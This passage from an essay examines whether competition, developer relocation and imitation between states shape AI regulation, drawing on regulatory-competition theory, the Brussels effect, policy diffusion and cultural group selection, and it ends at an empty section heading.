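In the theory of cultural group selection, such movement is selective migration. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game-theoretic study of AI users, developers and regulators, suggests that blocs with different AI rules would compete through cultural group selection, as developers move to regimes that favour them and regulators imitate more successful blocs. It leaves modelling that competition to future research.

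### From choosing a town to the race to the bottom

The oldest theory of this kind of competition is optimistic. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) starts from the problem that people have a reason to understate what a government's services are worth to them, since they can then pay less tax and still use the services. But they reveal what they want when they choose where to live. If many towns offer different packages of services and taxes, parents can choose one with expensive schools and golfers one with a municipal course.

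The towns in this model do not need to respond to anyone. Tiebout wrote that the economic system "adopts" the local governments that attract the right number of residents, an idea he took from Armen Alchian, an economist who compared competition between firms to natural selection. Tiebout's theory is therefore already one of selection through migration, in which selection gives people the policies they prefer.

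Tiebout's result depends on strong assumptions. People must know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and have no jobs that tie them to one place. The result also assumes that nothing a town does helps or harms its neighbours. Tiebout recognised that lax policing in one town can hurt a neighbouring town, and thought that serious spillovers might justify joint government.

Oates and Schwab, in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), reached a similar result for investment. In their model, workers stay where they are and capital moves freely. Each locality sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. More capital raises wages, so residents accept more pollution, but only until the extra wages no longer make up for the dirtier air. The localities also tax capital only enough to cover the services it uses, because a higher tax would drive away investment and cost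 more in wages than it raised. Both choices are the best for society as a whole in the model.

Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, used this model to attack the belief that American states would race to the bottom without federal pollution standards. He asked why competition among states for factories should be harmful if competition among sellers of ordinary goods is desirable. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, had responded to an earlier version of Revesz's view by arguing that competition among states would fail without federal minimum standards. Swire's title separates two questions that the phrase "race to the bottom" combines, whether competition makes rules laxer and whether it makes people worse off.

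The answer to the second question depends largely on who suffers the harm. A state whose factories send smoke over the border gets the jobs and taxes while its neighbours breathe much of the smoke, so it allows too much pollution. Revesz notes that this would happen even if no factory could move.

The optimistic result also does not hold when firms are large. Oates and Schwab assumed that many small localities compete for capital that comes in small amounts. In a later model that Revesz describes, economies of scale let a few big plants serve the whole market, and competition can make pollution rules either too lax or too strict. A government might set laxer rules than its neighbours to attract the only plant, or stricter ones so that the plant goes to a neighbour.

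Governments may also want something other than their residents' welfare. Even an honest government that relies on taxing capital collects revenue from each new factory, on top of the wages the factory brings, so it relaxes its pollution limits too far. A government that has attracted industry with subsidies loses money on each new factory and has a reason to be too strict. A government that cares little about safety would have lax rules even if no company could leave. Mobility changes the outcome only where a government would keep a rule if doing so did not drive the industry away.

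AI fits the optimistic models of regulatory competition badly. An AI system trained in one country can do harm in any other, a few developers and countries dominate frontier development, and several governments have made leadership in AI a national goal.

### When a developer leaves and when a government yields

Suppose country A has a testing rule that costs a developer $3 million, and country B has no such rule. If moving costs $5 million, the developer stays, because leaving would cost $2 million more than complying. If moving costs $2 million, it leaves and saves $1 million. In general, a developer leaves when the rule at home costs more than the rule abroad plus the move. In the second case, country A could keep the developer by trimming the rule until it costs just under $2 million. It would have to give up the whole rule only if moving were free.

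Governments seldom know what a move would cost, and a developer that dislikes a rule has an incentive to claim that moving would be cheap. Let $p$ be the chance, in the government's view, that moving costs only 2. In that case the developer leaves if the rule stays. Hosting the developer is worth 6 to the government in taxes, jobs and influence. An untested developer causes expected harm of 4, all of it in the country where it works. If the government keeps the rule, it gets 6 when the developer stays and 0 when it leaves, or $6(1-p)$ on average. If it drops the rule, it gets 6 − 4 = 2. It therefore yields to the threat to leave when $p$ is above two thirds.

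If the harm falls equally on both countries, A still suffers 2 of the 4 even if the rule drives the developer out. Keeping the rule is then worth $6(1-p) - 2p$, and dropping it is worth 6 − 2 = 4, so the government now yields when $p$ is above one quarter. A developer whose move would really cost 5 can therefore get the rule repealed by threatening to leave, even though it never would. The Price equation counts this repeal as a change within countries because no AI activity has moved, and a count of relocations would miss it.

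A race to the bottom requires each country to have something to lose. Suppose each country now hosts one developer and has the testing rule, moving costs 2, and everyone knows it. If only B drops the rule, both developers work in B and neither tests. The table gives A's result first, then B's.

| | Harm stays in the host country | Harm falls equally on both |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
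| A keeps it, B drops it | 0 and 4 | −4 and 8 |
| Both drop it | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

When the harm stays in the country where the developer operates, B would gain a second developer by dropping the rule, but it would also bear all the harm from both and end up with 4 instead of 6. The rule can therefore survive even though moving is cheap. But if both countries have already dropped it, neither will restore it alone.

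When both countries share the harm, B does better by undercutting A, and A must then follow to avoid ending up with −4. Both get 2 when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the structure that Revesz attributes to the race to the bottom.

A government that values hosting highly also gains by undercutting, even when all the harm is local. If each government values a developer at 10, B gets 20 − 8 = 12 by undercutting, more than the 10 it had before. But if moving costs 5, no developer leaves, and both governments do best to keep the rule in all these cases.

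An agreement to keep the testing rule would remove this temptation, but countries would still compete for developers. Revesz argues that states bound by a common pollution standard would compete in other ways, such as by weakening rules on worker safety. Countries with a common AI testing standard could still offer developers tax breaks, cheap electricity or permissive copyright law. They might then keep the testing rule but weaken other protections.

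### Comply, evade, leave or capture the regulator

In the example, the developer could only obey or move, and the government could only keep or drop the rule. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) gives both sides more choices. It models their decisions as a sequence, described in words rather than equations, and illustrates the model with cases from the history of technology law.

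Lancieri and colleagues begin with one country, whose government decides whether to regulate. If it does, it normally starts with conduct on its own territory, where it has police, agencies and information. A company can then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still supplying customers in the first. The government can tolerate evasion, spend more on enforcement, or extend its law to conduct abroad. The country ends up with no rule, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or the loss of the company's products. Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond.

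Competition among countries can lead to regulatory capture. A company that moves to escape a rule can share its gains with its new host country, which gives that country's government a reason to keep its own rules light. Ireland, for example, offered technology companies low taxes and light regulation within the European Union. The companies brought well-paid jobs and exports, which gave Ireland more reason to please them, while other EU countries bore part of the losses. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched some of the incentives. Lancieri and colleagues also say that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of EU data protection law. In the numerical example, this process would raise the value of hosting from 6 towards 10 as the industry grew, making undercutting attractive where it had not been before.

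Capture can also produce rules that burden foreign companies and protect domestic ones, so Lancieri and colleagues do not expect all countries to end up with light rules. The outcome depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies lose by adapting their products to each country.

If firms can adapt to local rules cheaply and governments tolerate some evasion, many local regimes can coexist, as they do in consumer protection. If separate rules are expensive, governments that broadly agree may harmonise them, as they partly did for reviewing international mergers. A large market with strict rules may instead set the standard for products sold elsewhere (the Brussels effect). If governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost, the world market breaks up. A commentary in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argues that this hurts small AI firms most, because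 only large ones can afford to operate everywhere.

For AI, Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmentation with occasional cooperation between allies. They think governments care enough about leading in AI to accept somewhat worse models in return for control over them. They also mention the risk of a race to the bottom, and see early signs of one in the pressure against privacy and AI safety laws. The desire to lead could make a government more willing to impose its rules on foreign companies, but also more afraid of losing its own companies.

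### Rules that follow the customer

A government can extend its law abroad by applying it to sales. Suppose country A requires tests for every model sold to its customers, wherever the developer is based. Testing still costs 3. A developer that moves to B pays 2 for the move and must test anyway, so it pays 5 instead of 3, and it would save nothing even if the move were free.

The developer can still stop selling in A. If testing costs 3 and A's customers bring in a profit of 10 before that cost, the developer keeps 7 and stays in the market. If they bring in only 2, it withdraws rather than lose 1. The government's power now depends on the size of its market instead of the cost of moving, which favours the United States, China and the European Union over small countries. If A's market is large, B also gains less by dropping its own rule, since A's developer would have to test wherever it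 moved.

Competition authorities in America and Europe can already prosecute a cartel that raises prices at home even if its members met abroad. The EU's AI Act likewise covers providers outside the EU if their systems affect the EU market. Other laws cover what a country's own companies do abroad. After an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires US-based companies to produce data under a warrant wherever they store it.

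These laws still leave gaps. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* describes how companies could base themselves in permissive countries and reach stricter markets through intermediaries. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. Lancieri and colleagues conclude that companies may have a reason to train elsewhere even if they sell in Europe. A rule on sales also does little to constrain a developer that does not sell in the country, even though criminals could steal its model and use it there.

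### What an AI developer can move

Well before the AI boom, Google used this gap between making a product and selling it. It scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use exception in copyright law, and then offered the service to Europeans. Copyright applies country by country, so the scanning did not infringe European law. Lancieri and colleagues compare the scanning to training an AI model.

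A developer can train a model in any data centre with enough suitable chips, and can often rent the chips without owning a building in the country. If export rules allow it, the developer can copy the finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to another continent within hours. A company can also move its legal headquarters without moving most of its staff. Rules that depend on where a model is trained or where a company is registered are therefore the easiest to escape.

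Developers can sometimes choose between national regulators while hardly moving at all. The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out systems under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that developers may pick the national sandbox they think is least strict, even though all of them operate under the same law.

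People move less readily than files. *Environmental Federalism* (Millimet, 2013) cites estimates that 2.1% of American college graduates moved to another state each year in the 2000s, compared with 1.2% of people who had only finished high school. Those moves required no visa and usually no new language. AI researchers are probably more mobile than the average graduate, and a few of them can matter a great deal, but a company that relocates cannot assume its staff will follow.

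Data centres hardly move, because they need land, cooling and a large power supply. Leaving is expensive once a company has built one, as in the case where moving cost 5, but choosing another country before building may cost almost nothing. A strict rule may therefore have little visible effect on existing data centres and still send the next one elsewhere. Customers stay too, so rules on sales are the hardest to avoid.

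### Evidence from pollution, labour and company law

Pollution rules for factories have differed from place to place for decades, so there is a long record of whether businesses move in response. The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that polluting production will shift to countries with lax rules.

Battery recycling clearly shifted from the United States to Mexico after the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen studied the shift in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*. Airborne lead fell sharply near the affected American plants, most of which recycled batteries. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and Mexican recyclers increased production. Birth outcomes worsened within two miles of the Mexican plants compared with areas slightly farther away. NBER's *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted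 Industry to Mexico* (2021) reports that more babies near the plants had a low birthweight.

Most industries reacted much less. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed the research and found that strict rules could reduce trade, jobs, productivity and the number of plants in the short run, especially in dirty and energy-intensive industries, but that these effects were small compared with general trends in production. One likely reason is that the rules cost little. In 2005, American manufacturing plants spent an average of 0.4% of their turnover on complying with them, and even paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries spent only about 1%.

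The European carbon market imposed larger costs. By one estimate, it raised spending on materials, including fuel, by 5% to 8% for regulated firms in power, cement, and iron and steel. Yet according to the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, the scheme cut carbon emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, and its effects on firms' economic results were either insignificant or positive.

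These findings may understate the power of mobile firms. Dechezleprêtre and Sato point out that governments might exempt important export industries from strict rules. If they do, few companies leave because the government has already relaxed its rules for them, as in the example of the threat. An AI rule could also cost a developer much more than 1% of turnover if it delayed a leading model by several months. On the other hand, national borders seem to make firms less likely to move. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (2014), a policy report from the London School of Economics, found job effects more likely within countries, where firms can relocate more easily, than between them.

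Even when some firms move, governments may not respond by loosening their rules. The United States provided a partial test in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave states more responsibility for the environment and cut federal funding. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) reviewed three studies of the period. One found that environmental quality and spending on pollution control mostly held steady or improved. Another found that industry spent more on pollution control than earlier trends predicted.

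The third study, by Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet, examined how states reacted to each other from 1977 to 1994. A state's spending on pollution control rose when its neighbours had strict rules and high spending, while lax neighbours had no detectable effect. A race to the bottom requires the opposite pattern. But federal pollution standards limited how far states could undercut each other throughout this period, and no authority sets a similar minimum for national AI rules.

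Company law is a better test of what happens when companies can move easily. An American company can register in a state where it does almost no business, and Delaware has long been the legal home of more than half of the country's large public companies. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) argues that competition among jurisdictions to supply company law can make it easier for companies to break other laws. *The Race to the Middle* predicts a less extreme result among American states, because companies want familiar rules that are compatible with those of other states, and because a state with mainstream rules runs less risk of federal intervention. An AI developer that sells in many countries may likewise prefer a familiar standard to the lightest one.

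*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. It described a regulatory race as requiring firms to cross borders because of differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. It found that both conditions held only in rare circumstances. More often, domestic politics led jurisdictions to adopt different rules, much like Tiebout's towns. Where rules became more alike, the cause was more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation.

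## The case that rules spread because states copy successful states

Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that jurisdictions imitate one another, and this imitation can spread strict rules as well as lax ones. If a country that requires careful testing of AI models also has a thriving AI industry, other governments may selectively imitate it, adopting its law in the hope of doing as well.

### How a norm passes from group to group

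Game theory explains why a norm that benefits a whole group can last once everyone follows it, but it less easily explains how the norm became common. Boyd and Richerson, in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), proposed that such norms can spread because people sometimes copy members of other groups who are better off. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 5*, a lesson based on their paper, contains a simple version of the model.

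Everyone in a group follows either norm 1 or norm 2 and meets other members at random. The table gives a person's payoff from a meeting.

| | The other person follows norm 1 | The other person follows norm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows norm 1 | $1+\delta+g$ | $1-h$ |
| Follows norm 2 | $1+g$ | $1$ |

Norm 1 might be to publish reports of dangerous faults in AI models in a common format. Any developer who reads a report learns something from it, which is the benefit $g$. If two developers both publish, they can also compare results, which is worth a further $\delta$. A developer who publishes when the other does not looks less reliable than its competitor and loses $h$.

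If a share $p$ of the group follows norm 1, its followers do better on average when $p\delta$ is greater than $(1-p)h$, or

$$p > p^* = \frac{h}{\delta+h}$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, the threshold $p^*$ is one third. Norm 1 takes over the group above this threshold and dies out below it. The size of $g$ doesn't affect this, because people receive $g$ whether or not they follow the norm themselves. Two groups with different histories can therefore keep different norms indefinitely, even if one norm is better for everybody.

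Now suppose that everyone in group A follows norm 1 and hardly anyone in group B does. From time to time, each person in B observes somebody else, and the better off the other person is, the more likely the observer is to copy them. The person observed is usually a neighbour, but with probability $m$ it is someone from A. Norm 1 gains followers in B when

$$m\,c > (1-m)\,p\,d$$

Here $c$ is the chance that a follower of norm 2 who observes someone from A copies them. Inside B, followers of norm 1 are at first worse off than their neighbours, so they are more likely to switch to norm 2 than followers of norm 2 are to switch to norm 1, and $d$ measures the difference between these two chances. If the condition holds up to $p^*$, norm 1 then takes over B without further help. The benefit $g$ now matters because it makes people in A better off and so raises $c$.

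With $\delta$ and $g$ both equal to 1, $h$ at 0.5 and the lesson's copying rule, $m$ must exceed about 2.3% for the norm to spread in a large population. The lesson's simulation started with norm 1 at 60% in one group and 10% in the other. The norm failed to take over the second group when 1% of observations crossed the border, but succeeded at 2%, with some help from random fluctuations. If $h$ doubles to 1, the required $m$ rises to 6.7%. If $g$ is instead five times as large, the required $m$ falls only to 2.0%. In this model, the disadvantage of adopting the norm early matters much more than the norm's benefit to the group.

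Norms can spread quickly by imitation. If $m$ is 5% in the same example, norm 1 goes from 10% to 90% of group B in a little over 20 rounds of observation. That would take about two decades if people reconsidered their norms once a year, whereas replacing whole groups would take centuries in Papua New Guinea. Imitation also lets a group combine norms from several sources, so a country could copy its testing rules from one neighbour and its accident-reporting system from another.

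The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that people can see which norm others follow and how well it serves them. The second is that people treat a stranger's success as a reason to copy, even though the stranger lives in a group with a different norm. The Cultural Evolution Society lesson defends the second assumption on psychological grounds but concedes that the first often fails.

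Unlike the people in the model, a state can use its legislature to change the rule for a whole country at once, so it can pass a good law without first persuading a third of the developers. But a similar threshold can appear between countries. A certificate that an AI model has passed its tests is worth more to a developer when foreign governments accept it, and the first country to require one bears the burden before that happens.

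Some researchers doubt that this is group selection. Individuals copy other individuals, and Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, finds it unclear at what level selection is acting. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the theory and its evidence, points out that no selection on biological fitness occurs, since nobody in the imitating group has to die or have fewer children. For AI rules, the name of the process matters little as long as the success of countries determines which rules spread. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* gives a more serious warning, comparing copied traits to viruses because they can spread whether or not they benefit their new hosts.

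### The German research laboratory

The German dye industry, with its company laboratories and state-funded university chemists, was so successful that foreigners could hardly miss it. In *The Coevolution of Industries and National Institutions*, Murmann (2002) collected data on every firm that made synthetic dyes between 1857 and 1914. German firms had about half of the world market by 1870. When the First World War began, they had about 85%, while Britain had 3.1%.

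Germany led the dye industry because it had more chemists, not because it had cheap materials or strong local demand. It imported much of its coal tar, the main raw material, from Britain, which also had a far larger textile industry to buy the dyes. German states had paid for chemistry teaching since the early nineteenth century, at first mainly to train doctors and pharmacists, and the universities produced more chemists than they could employ. Many of the rest started or joined dye firms. Of the 116 German firms that entered the industry, 91 failed, about the same proportion as in Britain and the United States, but because there were so many, they tried more ways of doing business. After 1877 the larger survivors set up laboratories where salaried chemists looked for new dyes and cheaper processes.

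Foreigners had many chances to see all this. About 10,000 Americans went to Germany for graduate study during the nineteenth century, and British dye firms employed German chemists. Yet by 1914 neither country had caught up. Few British firms hired graduates, so British universities had little reason to train organic chemists, and a firm that wanted them had to pay enough to bring them from Germany or Switzerland. This is the cost $h$ of following a norm that nobody nearby follows. In a survey of 502 chemists in British industry in 1902, only 59 had graduated from an institution of higher education. Around then, the British government gave its universities £26,000 a year, while Prussia alone gave its universities £476,000.

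Copying began in earnest when the First World War made chemistry a matter of national security. According to Murmann, Americans came to see their lack of an organic chemicals industry as a national problem during and after the war, and companies such as Du Pont helped build up research and teaching decades before the large-scale copying that followed the Second World War.

The case supports Boyd and Richerson's main point, since German arrangements spread abroad without any country disappearing. But they spread slowly. More than 40 years passed between Germany's first clear success and serious attempts to reproduce it, and fear of a military rival probably did as much as admiration to prompt those attempts. Firms copied products much faster. German firms had entered the industry by copying British and French dyes within a few years of their invention. An AI developer can likewise learn a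 rival's training method from a published paper, while a government that admires a foreign testing agency has to recruit inspectors, pay them and assign them work.

### Four reasons to adopt another country's policy

Political scientists study copying between states as policy diffusion, in which one government's policy choice changes the chance that others make the same choice. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett distinguished four mechanisms: learning, competition, coercion and emulation.

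Suppose country A has a law on testing AI models and country B is considering one. B learns from A if A's results change B's view of what the law does. For instance, A's inspectors may have found a dangerous fault before a model's release, while A's industry kept growing. Under competition, A's choice changes what B would gain from each option. If A repeals its law, B may follow to keep its developers, even if it still thinks testing works. Under coercion, a powerful state or an international organisation makes the policy a condition of something B needs, such as a loan, market access or AI chips. Under emulation, B adopts the law because countries it admires or resembles have done so and a modern state is expected to have one.

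Emulation in this sense differs from Waltz's, which is in these terms a mixture of learning and competition.

The four mechanisms often all predict that a policy will spread from leading countries to the rest. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which countries compete with each other, which resemble each other and which depend on a powerful lender. Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Simmons did this in *Competing for Capital* (2006), a study of bilateral investment treaties between 1960 and 2000. In these treaties a government promises to protect foreign investors' property and usually lets them take disputes to international arbitration. The government gives up some freedom to regulate in the hope of attracting capital, so the treaties resemble a promise of light AI rules.

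Elkins and colleagues measured competition by how similar countries were in the goods they exported, the markets they sold to and the conditions they offered investors. They measured coercion by dependence on the International Monetary Fund, learning by whether earlier treaties seemed to have brought in investment, and emulation by cultural ties such as a shared religion. Competition had the clearest effect, with governments more likely to sign investment treaties when their economic rivals had signed them. There was some evidence of coercion and learning, and less of emulation. The result fits the argument about mobile developers better than the argument about admired states, although treaties meant to attract investors are where competition is most likely to matter.

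The evidence that governments learn from each other is clearer where they can measure results. Craig Volden, in *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006), studied how American states ran a children's health insurance programme that began in 1997. States tended to copy those that had succeeded in getting more poor children insured. The states had a common goal, a similar legal framework and a single measure of success, all of which governments comparing AI regimes lack.

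Of the four mechanisms, only learning from results is selective imitation in the strict sense, meaning that a law would have spread less if the countries that had it had done badly. Coercion might well have spread the law just as far, because it depends on the power of the state that demands it. Emulation might have too, because governments are following their peers or a fashion. Competition can even spread a policy that leaves all its adopters worse off, as in the earlier example where two countries both dropped their testing rules.

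*Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms*, a field study in the Amazon, treats copying a successful group's norm as cultural group selection when the norm is a cause of the group's success. It adds that people may just as easily copy the group's other norms, including some that bring the group no benefit. A government that admires American AI companies and copies the layout of the American national AI strategy is imitating a successful state, but the layout is unlikely to have made the companies successful, so this copying would probably not count as cultural group selection.

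Learning and emulation are less distinct in practice. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, describe "copy the successful", "copy the prestigious" and "copy the majority" as rules of thumb that spare people from trying everything themselves. If a country's prestige comes from past successes, governments that follow it are learning indirectly from those results, although the prestige may outlast the success.

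### Rules that spread through a large market

Rules can also spread without one government copying another, when firms follow a large market's rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the theory in a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*.

Bradford set out five conditions. The market must be large enough that foreign firms will not give it up. Its regulators need the expertise and legal powers to enforce their rules, and its politicians must want strict ones. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers. Finally, firms must find it cheaper or simpler to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for Europe. When all five conditions hold, a customer in Brazil or India gets a product built to European rules even though no law there requires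 it.

This is the de facto Brussels effect. A de jure effect may follow, in which other governments pass similar laws. Exporters that already meet the EU standard have a reason to lobby for it at home, so that local competitors bear the same costs.

Both effects depend on how many customers the EU has and how much they spend. They depend very little on the success of its AI industry, and Europe has few developers of frontier models. If EU-style AI rules spread, this would therefore be poor evidence that states copy the regimes of AI leaders. It would still have some connection to group success, since the EU's market is large partly because its economies grew rich and more countries joined, but that kind of success doesn't show whether the AI rules work.

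Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to the EU's draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They tentatively concluded that parts of it would have both effects. They thought a de facto effect was most likely for systems the Act classes as high-risk, especially those sold by large American technology companies. Their candidates included medical devices and software for hiring and managing workers.

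In their analysis, whether a rule spreads depends largely on how early in development a European version has to differ from the others. If a rule concerns the training data, a developer that wants two versions may have to train two models, and making one model that complies everywhere will usually be cheaper. If the rule only requires a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine, the developer can show it only in Europe. On this reasoning, EU rules on how models are built should spread further than EU rules on how companies present them.

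The final Act of 2024 went further than the draft by adding duties for providers of general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce serious risks. These duties apply to the model itself, so a developer that tests a model for Europe has also tested it for users elsewhere. In 2025 most leading Western developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on how to meet these duties, though Meta refused. It is hard to tell how much the code changed the signatories' behaviour, since several had already published their own safety policies. Firms have had little time to react to the rules for high-risk systems, where Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

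Europe's data protection law, in force since 2018, has a longer record, and the evidence is mixed. Christian Peukert and colleagues, in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), followed more than 110,000 websites before and after the law took effect. Websites, including those the law did not bind, sharply reduced their connections to outside technology companies. Jens Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), compared the privacy policies of American online services and found that many kept separate terms for Europeans and did not offer Americans the same protection. The two findings are compatible because a website's code is harder to split by country than its privacy policy.

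Firms can also keep a product out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that handle both images and text from the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. When a developer can make enough money elsewhere, the rule protects Europeans from that product but doesn't affect what other people get.

### What goes wrong when states copy

A government that wants to copy success must first work out what caused it, and in 1880 this would have been hard even for the German dye industry. One explanation was its chemists and laboratories. Another was that Germany had no effective patent protection before 1877, which let new firms start by copying foreign dyes. In France, the courts gave one company such a broad patent that at least seven competitors moved production to Switzerland, which had no patent law. Germany and Switzerland became the two largest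 producers. A foreign government could reasonably have decided to abolish patents instead of funding universities. Murmann accepts that weak patents helped German firms enter the industry, but attributes its long dominance mainly to the supply of trained chemists.

The American AI industry presents the same difficulty. A small country can match the United States' light federal rules by repealing a law, but it cannot reproduce American capital, researchers or the American home market. Governments are therefore likely to copy the features that are easy to reproduce, such as the rules.

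Many important parts of a regime are also hard to see from outside. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives an example from fishing crews. Neighbours can see the antenna on a boat that has a radio, so they can get a radio too. They cannot see a good bookkeeping system, which may spread only because crews without one go out of business. An AI law is like the antenna, since anyone can read and translate it. The judgement of experienced inspectors is more like the bookkeeping. But states almost never cease to exist, so hidden practices can rarely spread among them through the failure of those that lack them.

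Murmann, in *Knowledge and Competitive Advantage*, gives three reasons why national institutions are "hard to replicate and hard to imitate". They usually develop slowly, people only partly understand how they work, and changing them requires agreement among many parties with different interests. A law copied without the institutions that support it may have little effect. Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard examined 49 countries in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003). They found that legal institutions worked better where a country had developed its own law, had adapted foreign law to local conditions or had a population already familiar with its principles. How a country received its law mattered more than whether the law came from England, France, Germany or Scandinavia.

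The AI Act would be difficult to transplant because it relies on standards bodies, market inspectors, data protection authorities and courts that Europe already had. Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024) that the Act treats AI largely as a matter of product safety, and that a country that copies it may get weaker protection of fundamental rights than Europeans get from all their laws together. A count of AI laws would still include such a country among the adopters of the European model.

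Governments may also judge success too soon. In 1981 Chile replaced its public pension system with private individual accounts, and during the 1990s several other Latin American countries introduced similar systems. Kurt Weyland, in *Theories of Policy Diffusion* (2005), found that mental shortcuts explained this spread better than a careful weighing of evidence. Officials paid most attention to a striking example nearby, drew firm conclusions from a few years of good returns and stayed close to the original design. Argentina, one of the imitators, nationalized its private pension accounts in 2008.

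Early results are especially misleading for rules against rare disasters. Suppose a lax AI regime adds 1 to a country's income each year but carries a 2% yearly risk of an accident that costs 100. On average, laxity loses the country 1 a year. But the chance of getting through ten years without an accident is 0.98^10, or about 82%. So about four times in five, governments that compare the two regimes after a decade will see that the lax country did better every year, and if they copy successful countries, they will copy its laxity. A cautious country looks worse than it is, because other governments can see what its testing costs but not the accidents it prevented.

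More examples make the evidence less misleading. If five countries are lax for ten years and their risks are independent, the chance that none of them has an accident falls to about 36%. But when many countries run the risk, an accident is likely, and if the harm crosses borders, the countries that kept their safeguards will suffer too.

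## The case that selection between states is too weak to shape AI rules

States can compete for power, lose developers and copy each other's laws without selection having much effect on how they regulate AI. To shape those rules, selection has to work faster than governments rewrite their laws and have a larger effect than luck, and sceptics doubt that it does either. Some also reject cultural group selection as an explanation of any human society.

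### States seldom die

In early modern Europe, some states grew at the expense of others through war, but few states today risk losing their independence. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) examined which states had died since 1816 and why. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, for example through conquest or occupation.

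Such deaths used to be common. Fazal (2022) reports in *The Return of Conquest?* that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period. Fazal also notes, in a book on the subject, that nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 are gone.

After 1945, violent state deaths almost stopped. North Vietnam did take over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990 before an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, although the United States annexed no land. Fazal attributes the change mainly to a norm against conquest that the victors of the Second World War wrote into the UN Charter. Nuclear weapons also made great powers more careful, and trade let countries obtain foreign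 resources without invading anyone. About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later returned.

Fazal found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival, and location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. Poland disappeared in the eighteenth century when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it among themselves. A well-governed state could therefore die because of its location while a badly governed one elsewhere survived. Similarly, a country's AI industry can suffer, whatever the country's rules, if two larger powers restrict the chip trade to hurt each other.

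State deaths were also too rare to spread an institution quickly. Suppose the world has 65 states, about a third of today's number, and half of them have a useful institution. One state dies every three years, always one without the institution, and no new states appear. The institution would still take almost 90 years to spread to 90% of states.

Secure borders can even protect bad institutions. Fazal cites research by the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that rulers of weak states no longer had to prepare for invasion. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could focus on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend his borders.

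States still take land from each other, but usually in small pieces. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, used more complete data than earlier studies and found that attempts to conquer parts of states had remained far more common than scholars had recognised. Before 1945, states often started a war and then occupied a large area, but since then they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of the land seldom explains these seizures, and that officers often order them for the sake of their own careers. Gains this small hardly change either side's resources, so they give little advantage to either side's institutions.

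Russia tried to take a whole country when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls the invasion an outlier but describes the norm against conquest as crumbling. If that norm fails, conquest may again eliminate more states.

The number of state deaths depends partly on how death is defined. In *How States Die*, Lemke proposes different definitions of a state and its death, and treats Somalia as having died in 1991, when its government collapsed. Under Fazal's definition, Somalia survived because no foreign power took over its foreign policy.

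Defenders of the theory can accept most of this, because an industry can shrink while its country survives, as happened with the dye industry in Britain. The rarity of state death weakens comparisons between AI and the wars of early modern Europe, but selection could still work through growth, migration and imitation.

### Centuries of selection and months of lawmaking

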